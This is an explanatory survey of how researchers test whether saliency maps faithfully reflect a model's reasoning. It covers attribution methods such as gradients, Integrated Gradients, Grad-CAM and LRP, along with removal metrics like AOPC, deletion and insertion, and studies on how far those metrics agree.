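# Testing whether saliency maps are faithful: feature removal and human studies

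## What a saliency map claims and what would make it faithful

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the map is a heatmap over the photograph. For a text classifier, the parts are words, and darker shading marks higher scores. Procedures that produce these maps are called attribution methods, and researchers have proposed dozens of them. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Both uses fail if the map is wrong about the model. Researchers test the maps mainly by removing the features with the highest scores and measuring how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls, or by showing the maps to people and measuring what they can do with them.

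A saliency map is specific to one input and one output. A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, but it computes a score for every class, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Some maps use positive values for evidence in favour of the class and negative values for evidence against it. Others show only the size of each value.

How the scores are drawn affects what a saliency map shows. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest, and that the map may look almost entirely black unless those scores are capped. Some methods also multiply each score by the pixel's value, which gives a sharper picture but means that a pixel with the value zero can never light up. If the software stores black as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will never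 highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

### How attribution methods produce the scores

The simplest method is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a pixel much more loosely, as one the network is "looking at".

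The gradient can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have produced the output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a neutral baseline such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature's value. With a baseline of x = 0, the average gradient in the example is one half and the change is 2, so x receives a score of 1, the whole of the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

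Guided Backprop changes the backward pass that computes the gradient. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) lets the signal travel back through such a unit only where both the unit's original input and the returning signal are positive. The resulting pictures are sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient.

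SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and takes the mean. Smilkov and colleagues averaged the maps because they observed that the derivative for a single pixel can vary widely between two images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values in each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy maps instead of the mean. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) describe the squared version as unpublished, although it was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code.

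*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids (14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks), each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The method weights each grid by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. The result, stretched to the size of the photograph, is a soft blob, but it distinguishes between classes. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covered the cat and the "dog" map covered the dog, while Guided Backprop gave nearly the same map for both classes.

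Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and redistributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same at every layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so different rules can satisfy them and produce different maps.

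### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Some authors call this fidelity or correctness. A map is plausible to the extent that it convinces people or matches what they would have marked themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction for language models and criticized many researchers for conflating the two. A third property, usefulness, is how much the map helps people with tasks such as predicting the model's output or catching its errors.

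Suppose a classifier is trained to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stands on snow and no husky does, so it learns to detect snow. It then correctly classifies a new photograph of a wolf on a snowy hillside. One attribution method highlights the wolf's ears and muzzle. This map is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier did not use those features. A second method highlights the snow. This map is faithful, though most people would think the method had failed. Anyone who chose between the two maps by eye would pick the unfaithful one and miss the evidence that the classifier relies on snow.

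Such a classifier is easy to build. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained one on 20 hand-picked photographs. On 60 more, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The same thing can happen without anyone planning it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image search results to tell doctors from nurses. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. That fits what the maps suggested, although a more balanced training set might well have raised accuracy even if the maps had shown something else.

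A saliency map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighting doesn't show which words the model used.

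Conversely, a faithful explanation may be useless. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the only fully faithful explanation of a network might be a complete description of it, which nobody could read. They infer that, in general, more faithful explanations are typically harder to interpret. This seems too strong. The map of the snow is faithful and takes a second to understand, though it is hard to accept because it is surprising.

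A saliency map therefore improves people's understanding of a model only if the map reflects the model and people can turn that accuracy into understanding (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*). Evidence about one of these conditions is not evidence about the other.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A heatmap reduces a large non-linear calculation to one number per feature and treats the features' contributions as if they were independent. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that there will always be some input for which the heatmap doesn't match the model's calculation. They argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of trying to prove that it is not perfectly faithful.

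### What "important to the model" can mean

Even a perfect saliency map depends on a definition of "important". A feature may be important because changing it slightly would change the output, because deleting it would, or because it is enough to produce the output by itself. The same feature in the same model can be important by one of these definitions and not by another.

Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. A small change to the first input changes the output, but a small change to the second does not, so the plain gradient gives all the credit to the first. But setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so the two matter equally by deletion, and neither is enough on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to compare Integrated Gradients, which gives all the credit to the first input, with a cost-sharing rule from economics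 that splits it equally. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

Text produces the opposite pattern. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives a short film review as an example: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either "great" or "liked" is enough to reveal the reviewer's opinion, so a model that can use both words may lose nothing when one is deleted. A test that deletes one word at a time would then rate both as unimportant, even though both are important by the standard of sufficiency.

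The question a map is meant to answer can also vary. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". Fur texture may decide between two breeds of dog but have little to do with why the model classified the image as a dog rather than a cat.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices such as what counts as the absence of a feature and which baseline the method compares the input with. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two maps rank the features in the same order. They think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct.

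That is right about the two-input model, where each answer is true in some sense, but a map can also be wrong on all three meanings. An example is a map that highlights the ears for the imagined wolf classifier, which does not use them. Changing the ears slightly or deleting them has no effect on the output, and ears with no snow behind them do not produce the answer "wolf".

### Testing without an answer key

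We can say which map of the wolf classifier is wrong because the example stipulates what the model uses. For a real network, nobody has that information. As Hooker and colleagues point out, if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it. Researchers can check a map against a known answer only in artificial tasks, where the experimenter writes the rule.

It is hard to tell why a saliency map looks strange. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that the speckle in plain gradient maps might be faithful, with scattered pixels really driving the decision, or might be an artefact of the gradient. They had no ground truth, so like others before them they inspected the maps by eye, checking for instance whether the highlights stayed on the object. Another substitute for ground truth is a box that a person draws around the object, with maps scoring higher when their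 highlights fall inside it. But a model may properly use the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf, and those pixels would be counted as errors because they fall outside the box. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of a map's quality can measure only its plausibility, since people who could recognise the faithful map would already understand the model.

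Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. In tests with experts on real tasks, doctors might make diagnoses using the explanations while the researcher measures whether they find more errors or learn something new. These tests give the most direct evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive. Tests with people on simplified tasks can use lay volunteers, who might choose the better of two explanations or say how the input would have to change to alter the output. They might also do forward simulation, in which they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Tests without people use a formal measure that a computer can calculate.

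Formal measures are easy to compute, but it is hard to choose one that reflects something people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these measures were most appropriate for kinds of models that experiments with people had already validated. But Baer and colleagues report that most of the field relies on computed scores and that user studies are comparatively rare.

Removal metrics are the best-known tests that don't involve people. If a map ranks features correctly by importance, removing the top-ranked features should change the model's output a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should hardly change it. A computer can check this on thousands of inputs, and compare the result with removing features at random, without anyone deciding what a good map looks like. The imagined wolf classifier should stop predicting "wolf" when the snow is covered, but not when the wolf is. The weakness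 of these tests is that removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss. Grey patches may distort the output of a network that wasn't trained on any, and this classifier may treat white patches as more snow.

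## Removing regions from a fixed model

The replacement problem is easy to avoid with handwritten digits. In MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, almost every pixel is close to black or white, so an experimenter can remove a pixel's contribution by switching it to the opposite color. Bach and colleagues used this method, which they called pixel flipping, to check the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They coded white as −1 and black as 1, multiplied chosen pixels by −1, and ran the altered digits through a network they had trained to 99.2% accuracy, without retraining it.

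Flipping the pixels with the highest scores first made the network's score for the correct digit fall quickly, and eventually another digit scored higher. Starting with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero made the correct digit's score fall much more slowly, as it should if the ranking is correct.

Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank. A 3 differs from an 8 partly by the empty space on its left, and flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Filling in these pixels removes evidence for a 3 but also adds evidence for an 8, and the fall in the score for 3 doesn't separate the two effects.

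Colour photographs have no such natural opposite. Bach and colleagues pointed out that a grey box would hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur, and thought each category might need its own kind of mask.

### The region-perturbation test

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) adapts the test to photographs and uses random colours as the replacement for every category. It compares LRP with the plain gradient and deconvolution. Deconvolution resembles Guided Backprop, but it blocks the returning signal only where that signal is negative, regardless of the unit's original input.

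For each photograph, the test runs as follows:

1. Compute a map for the class that the network predicts, divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and rank the squares by their scores.
2. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked square with a random colour, with all colours equally likely.
3. Run the damaged image through the network and record the score for the original class.
4. Leave that square damaged, replace the next one in the ranking, and record the score again. Stop after 100 squares.

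Each square covers 0.157% of the image, so by the end 15.7% of it is noise. Samek and colleagues repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of the random colours. They averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, mostly photographs of objects, and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. As a baseline, they replaced squares in random order.

They used random colours because, in their view, a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They therefore did not want a replacement that erased only one kind of information.

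Because the deletions accumulate, the test can detect features that are redundant with each other. In the film review that contains both "great" and "liked", deleting both words lowers the score, so a map that ranks them highest gets credit at the second deletion.

Samek and colleagues called this order most relevant first (MoRF). They summarised the results with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

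AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to k = L and averaged over all images

Here f is the class score, x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. Each term is how far the score has fallen by step k, so AOPC is the average fall. A higher AOPC is better because if a map puts the important regions first, the score falls early and that fall counts at every later step.

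Suppose a model computes 4a + 3b + 1c + 0d, every input is 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0. The score with no inputs removed is 8, and a correct map ranks the inputs a, b, c, d, from most to least important.

| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order (a, b, c, d) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Random order, on average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
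| Reversed order (d, c, b, a) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |

In the correct order the falls are 0, 4, 7, 8 and 8. They add up to 27, and dividing by 5 gives 5.4.

AOPC depends only on the order of a map's scores, not their sizes. A map with the values 4, 3, 1 and 0 gets 5.4, and so does a map with the values 100, 3, 2 and 1, which greatly overstates the importance of a. An AOPC value is also hard to interpret by itself. In this model the best possible value is 5.4 and the worst is 2.6, but for a real network nobody knows the best possible value, because finding it would mean trying every order. The random baseline is the only reference point that is easy to get.

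On all three datasets, LRP had the highest AOPC, followed by deconvolution and then the plain gradient. The plain gradient did worse than random order on SUN397 but clearly better than random on MIT Places, at least in the first steps. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. Samek and colleagues suggested that its gradients were less reliable on SUN397 because those images lay outside its training distribution.

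All five authors had helped develop LRP, the winning method. They argued that the test does not favour LRP by design, since it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and does not use LRP's rule that total relevance stays the same at every layer. That seems right, but the test does favour one meaning of "important". The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while the test measures the effect of replacing a whole square with noise. Samek and colleagues wrote that sensitivity analysis, their name for the gradient method, targets "a slightly different problem". A low AOPC therefore doesn't show that a gradient map is wrong about small changes.

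The methods beat random order by much more on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene photographs. Samek and colleagues think this is because a cluttered scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere, so even a randomly chosen square is likely to matter, whereas the background of an object is less important.

AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, the AOPC of its maps tracked its accuracy during training. They saw this as a possible way to judge networks without labelled test images. But it complicates judging maps, because a higher AOPC may come from a better network rather than a better attribution method.

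### The reverse order and the choice of replacement

Samek and colleagues also removed regions from the bottom of the ranking upward, an order they called least relevant first (LeRF). They then measured the average gap between the two curves, the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), which is larger for better maps:

ABPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(xₖ under LeRF) − f(xₖ under MoRF)], summed and averaged in the same way

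For the correct map of the four-input model, the LeRF curve is the bottom row of the table. The gaps between it and the top row are 0, 4, 6, 4 and 0, which average 2.8. A map with the reverse ranking would score −2.8.

Samek and colleagues introduced ABPC to compare replacement values. A good replacement should destroy the evidence in important regions without disturbing the network when it covers unimportant ones. Using LRP maps on SUN397, they tried four:

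- uniformly random colours, as in the main test
- random colours drawn to match the statistics of real photographs
- the average colour at that position across all images
- a blurred version of the region

Blurring left the score fairly flat even when it covered the most relevant regions, presumably because the network could still recognise what was there. Filling regions with the average colour lowered the score only gradually. Both kinds of random colour gave much larger gaps between the curves, but they also made the LeRF curve fall faster. If the least relevant regions really are irrelevant, a fall in that curve suggests that the network is reacting to the noise itself.

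The comparison is also somewhat circular. It relies on LRP maps being good enough to reveal which replacement works best, and the same kind of replacement is then used to show that LRP maps are good. Samek and colleagues acknowledged that ABPC reflects the quality of the map, the class score and the replacement all at once. The two removal orders can also produce different rankings of saliency methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), the ranking by LeRF was the reverse of the ranking by MoRF.

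### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the pair of scores that seem to be best known in later work on image models. Their attribution method, also called RISE, needs no access to the network's internals. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times, records the class probability each time, and assigns high importance to pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high.

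The deletion score is close to the MoRF test. It sets pixels to zero, starting with the most important, until none are left. The probability of the predicted class is plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, and the score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. The insertion score starts instead from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again starting with the most important. A good map makes the probability rise early, so higher is better.

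Petsiuk and colleagues used a plain replacement for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion, because each worked poorly for the other score. When pixels are restored to a plain canvas, the outline of the restored area can look like an object; their example is an oval patch that the classifier might take for a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids these sharp outlines, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method. Blurring small regions didn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from what the blur leaves behind.

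On ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE also did best on a second network. But the deletion test somewhat favors RISE, because RISE works out a pixel's importance by dimming parts of the image to zero, and the test also sets pixels to zero.

With the same replacement value, insertion is LeRF in reverse, because restoring the top 10% of pixels to an empty canvas produces the same image as removing the bottom 90%. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) therefore reports only MoRF and LeRF, which can be converted into deletion and insertion scores.

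In the four-input model, deletion and insertion always rank two maps the same way. At every step, the contributions of the top-ranked inputs and the remaining inputs add up to 8, so a map that does better on one score does better on the other by the same amount. The two tests can rank maps differently only if features interact or the tests use different replacement values.

Suppose a photograph has four patches, two showing a dog and two showing only grass. A classifier gives "dog" a score of 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. A map ranks the left dog first, then the grass, and the right dog last. This map is perfect on insertion, because the score jumps to 1 as soon as the left dog appears. It does as badly as possible on deletion, because the score stays at 1 until the right dog is removed.

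Suppose a different classifier gives "bicycle" a score of 1 if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise, and a map ranks the left wheel first, then two patches of road, and the right wheel last. The deletion result is perfect, since removing the left wheel immediately lowers the score to 0. The insertion result is as bad as possible, since the score stays at 0 until the right wheel appears. Both maps wrongly rank an important patch last, but deletion and insertion each reveal this mistake in only one of the two cases.

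Deletion therefore favors maps that highlight regions necessary for the model's prediction, while insertion favors maps that highlight regions sufficient for it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that two closely related scores for text can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute such conflicts to choices that the usual definition of faithfulness leaves open.

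Real maps can also do well on one score and badly on the other. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on a model that takes in both images and text, using 1,000 photographs from a captioning dataset. It measured how likely the model found its original answer, on a scale where a blank image gives 0 and the intact image 100. Restoring the top 15% of pixels to a blank canvas raised the score to 23.5 for a method called TAM, compared with 14.4 for the next best method. But removing the top 15% from the original image lowered the score only to 79.3 for TAM, compared with 59.5 for the best method, and only two methods did worse than TAM. This looks like the photograph with two dogs, in that the pixels TAM picked out were unusually good at restoring the answer but the model could manage without them, though the scores alone can't confirm that explanation.

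The shape of the highlights also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary details early. Its authors prefer deletion because it starts with the real image, whereas insertion starts with an artificial one. This is a good argument when the probability collapses quickly, since the early steps then largely decide the deletion score. If the probability stays high for many steps, much of the area under the curve comes from images that are just as artificial.

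### How papers in 2026 use these scores

Removal scores are still the usual evidence that a new attribution method is faithful, but the test has no standard version. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran several versions in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output when blurred and distorted copies of the image replace everything else. They measured insertion, starting from a grey canvas, and deletion, both with the most relevant pixels first. They also removed pixels from least to most relevant, replacing them with the average value of each colour channel. In further tests, they removed pixels in both orders and filled the gaps with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels.

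In the least-relevant-first test on one network, SEAMS scored 68.1, compared with 61.9 for the next best method and 54.0 for Integrated Gradients. Trędowicz and colleagues call this test "pixel deletion", but higher scores are better, unlike in RISE's deletion test. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels and estimated the rest, the model gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method. The margin is large, but SEAMS should do well on this test because it explicitly looks for pixels that are enough to preserve the output.

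Trędowicz and colleagues also found that a longer search could improve one score and worsen another. Going from 50 to 500 steps raised the least-relevant-first score from 64.9 to 68.3, but lowered the probability in the 10% test from 79.6% to 73.1%. They attribute this to the longer search selecting fewer pixels. The map then contains less information about how the remaining pixels rank, but the 10% test still depends on that ranking.

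In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) instead replaced removed pixels with random noise that had the same mean and spread as the image. They trained a classifier together with a second network that produces the maps. The classifier saw this noise during training, so the noise should disturb it less than it would an ordinary model. On 500 ImageNet photographs, they removed or restored pixels in 50 equal groups, starting with the most important. Their maps scored 57.5% on insertion and 16.0% on deletion, compared with 57.2% and 18.7% for maps made by sliding a patch over the image and recording how far the class probability falls.

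The difference on insertion is tiny, and the overall scores don't show that the curves cross. The sliding-patch maps did better on both tests for roughly the first 20% of pixels, which are the ones most people would look at. After that, the new method's maps did better. Someone who cares mainly about the brightest part of a map might reasonably choose the sliding-patch method despite its worse overall score.

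AOPC and ABPC are also still in use. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, uses both and computes AOPC in descending, ascending and random order. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses them on models that outline structures in 3D scans, but it leaves out step zero and divides by the number of removals. In the four-input example, this would turn an AOPC of 5.4 into 6.75, so readers can't compare values across papers without checking the formula. The medical paper also removes regions in the same way as the method that produced its maps, so the scores test faithfulness only under that kind of removal, as its authors acknowledge.

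Other researchers use the scores to compare models. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained one image network on bird species and another on written descriptions of birds, then fine-tuned both to recognise species. They removed patches in both orders and replaced them with the median colour of the training images. The network trained on descriptions was more sensitive to losing its most salient patches. Kibria and Lafond read this as a difference between the networks, but it could also mean that the attribution methods produce more faithful maps for one network than the other.

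Even the removal order can be unclear. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) compared the maps from a new kind of network with those from Grad-CAM, RISE and others by removing pixels and measuring accuracy. They write that they removed the most salient pixels first, which should make accuracy fall quickly if a map is good. But they praise the methods that kept accuracy high, and they later describe the task as zeroing irrelevant pixels, so they probably removed the least salient pixels first. If they did remove the most salient pixels first, the results would mean the opposite of what they conclude, and removing pixels at random would beat every method in the comparison.

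## Whether removal metrics agree with one another

If removal metrics all measured faithfulness well, they would mostly agree on which attribution method is best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Richard Tomsett, Dan Harborne and colleagues tested this on one small image network and found that the metrics often disagreed.

Researchers have borrowed two terms from psychological testing to assess removal metrics. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Nobody can check directly whether a removal metric is valid, because that would require a saliency map known to be correct. Researchers can check whether it is reliable, though, and an unreliable metric can't be valid.

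### One network and five kinds of map

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and made maps for all 10,000 test images. They used four attribution methods:

- the plain gradient, ignoring its sign
- gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation
- SHAP, which estimates each pixel's share of the output using a rule from game theory

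They added an edge detector, which highlights outlines in the photograph without using the network. Its pictures resemble some real saliency maps, but a good metric should score them poorly.

For both removal orders, they computed AOPC, the average fall in the class score. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one after another, and replaced them with either the dataset mean or random colours. For a third metric, they removed each of 100 pixels separately, recorded the fall and put the pixel back before removing the next. This metric was the correlation between these falls and the pixels' values in the map.

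When the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF), gradient × input did best if they were replaced with the dataset mean, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first (LeRF), the ranking did not depend on the replacement value, but it was the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last. On the single-pixel correlation, every method averaged close to zero.

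### Agreement from image to image

These rankings are averages over thousands of images, but a doctor looking at one scan needs to know about one map. Tomsett and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods separately for each image and measured how well the rankings matched, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking. An alpha of 0 means the rankings differ as much as random ones would, and a negative value means they differ even more. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

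| Metric | Dataset mean | Random colours | Dataset mean, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, partly because MoRF ranked the edge detector low on most images, which made the rankings more alike. When only the four real attribution methods were ranked, alpha fell to 0.37.

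A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the metric is unreliable. In psychology, several raters judge the same person, but here every image is different, so one method might really be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks. Even then, a method's average score would be a poor guide to whether a particular map is faithful.

A high alpha isn't enough to show that a metric is useful, either. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same statistic to metrics that don't involve removal. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two of them from the target class, and checked whether the map's positive and negative values fell on the right photographs. On ImageNet the alphas ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, mostly well above those for removal metrics. But Fresz and colleagues point out that a map highlighting a single pixel could get a perfect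 score while telling people nothing helpful.

### Why the two removal orders disagreed

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversed ranking. One is that LeRF favours maps that look like edge detection, because these maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and filling such areas with the dataset mean destroys little that the network needs. Under MoRF, the same maps do badly because replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean changes the edge's contrast but doesn't erase it. The edge-like maps got better MoRF scores when the pixels were replaced with random colours, which destroy edges more thoroughly.

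The other reason is that SHAP and gradient × input give some pixels negative values, marking them as evidence against the class. LeRF removes the most negative pixels first, which should raise the class probability. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could hardly rise on those. Under LeRF, both methods did worse than random removal overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower.

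A third possible reason for disagreement on individual images is that the model's prediction changes easily for some images whatever is removed, so the scores partly measure how easily it changes. For SHAP, the MoRF and LeRF scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. The paper defines a high score as good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so SHAP tended to look good on one test for the same images where it looked bad on the other. Frog images fit this pattern, with better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes.

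Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset and warn that their results show only that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Some later authors omit this warning. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, cite the study as showing that the best method on one metric is often the worst on another. Sarpong and Commey's advice to use several metrics and report the disagreements is still good, and Tomsett and colleagues recommend much the same.

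### More ways of removing pixels

Later studies found the same problem on larger networks. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked several attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs. They combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two networks into 40 versions of the test. The versions produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF.

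They explain this by comparing each map with random removal. Suppose the class probability averages R when patches are removed in random order. A perfect MoRF curve would drop to 0 at once, so a map can beat random removal by at most R. A perfect LeRF curve would stay at 1, so the limit is 1 − R. Gentle replacements, such as realistic patches from an image generator, keep R high, which leaves MoRF plenty of room to separate good maps from bad ones. Harsh replacements lower R and leave more room under LeRF. But the extra room was of little use with the harshest replacements, because random removal beat established methods in both orders.

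Blücher and colleagues therefore subtracted the MoRF score from the LeRF score, which is essentially the ABPC measure that Samek and colleagues had used to compare replacements. This cut the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly among the weaker methods. But when Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried the combined score with more attribution methods and replacements in *Back to the Baseline*, some disagreement remained.

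### A test on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. They tested a model that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, using 116 scans. The model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and updates its representation of each patch by mixing in information from the others. Numbers called attention weights set how much each patch contributes.

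Three of the four removal methods painted over the patches, one with black, one with white, and one with the darkest value in the scan itself. The black and white values were both far outside the range of brightness in the test scans. The fourth method, attention masking, sets the attention weights of the removed patches to zero, so no information from them reaches the rest of the network. It needs no replacement value, but a network that has never worked with missing patches may still behave oddly.

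The table gives the area under the confidence curve as patches are removed, starting with the most relevant. A lower area is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, one of the two best methods, follows the attention weights through the layers and uses gradients to relate them to a class.

| Removal method | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
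| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best map barely beat random removal, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The gap was wide with attention masking. The scores of the two good methods hardly changed between the two removal methods, but the random baseline did, as Blücher and colleagues' argument would predict. Black patches seem to have ruined the model's predictions almost immediately, whichever patches were removed first, so a good ranking had little chance to help.

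Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their deletion results support a weaker claim. The same two methods came first and second all four times, never more than 0.010 apart. The removal method had a much larger effect on whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. The order of the other methods is harder to judge, partly because the paper gives two different attention-masking scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for one version of GMAR.

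They also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while a map of raw attention weights is the same for every class. A test that tracks confidence in one class therefore gives Grad-CAM an advantage. To remove this advantage, they averaged each method's maps over the three classes and used the absolute size of the gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while a simple map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407.

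They take this as a sign that part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from knowing the class. That is probably right, but it doesn't make the lead undeserved. Someone who asks why the model called a scan malignant wants a map for "malignant", and a map that can't distinguish between classes is less useful for that. Grad-CAM also normally keeps only positive evidence, so using absolute gradients changes the method, and the averaging may not explain the whole drop.

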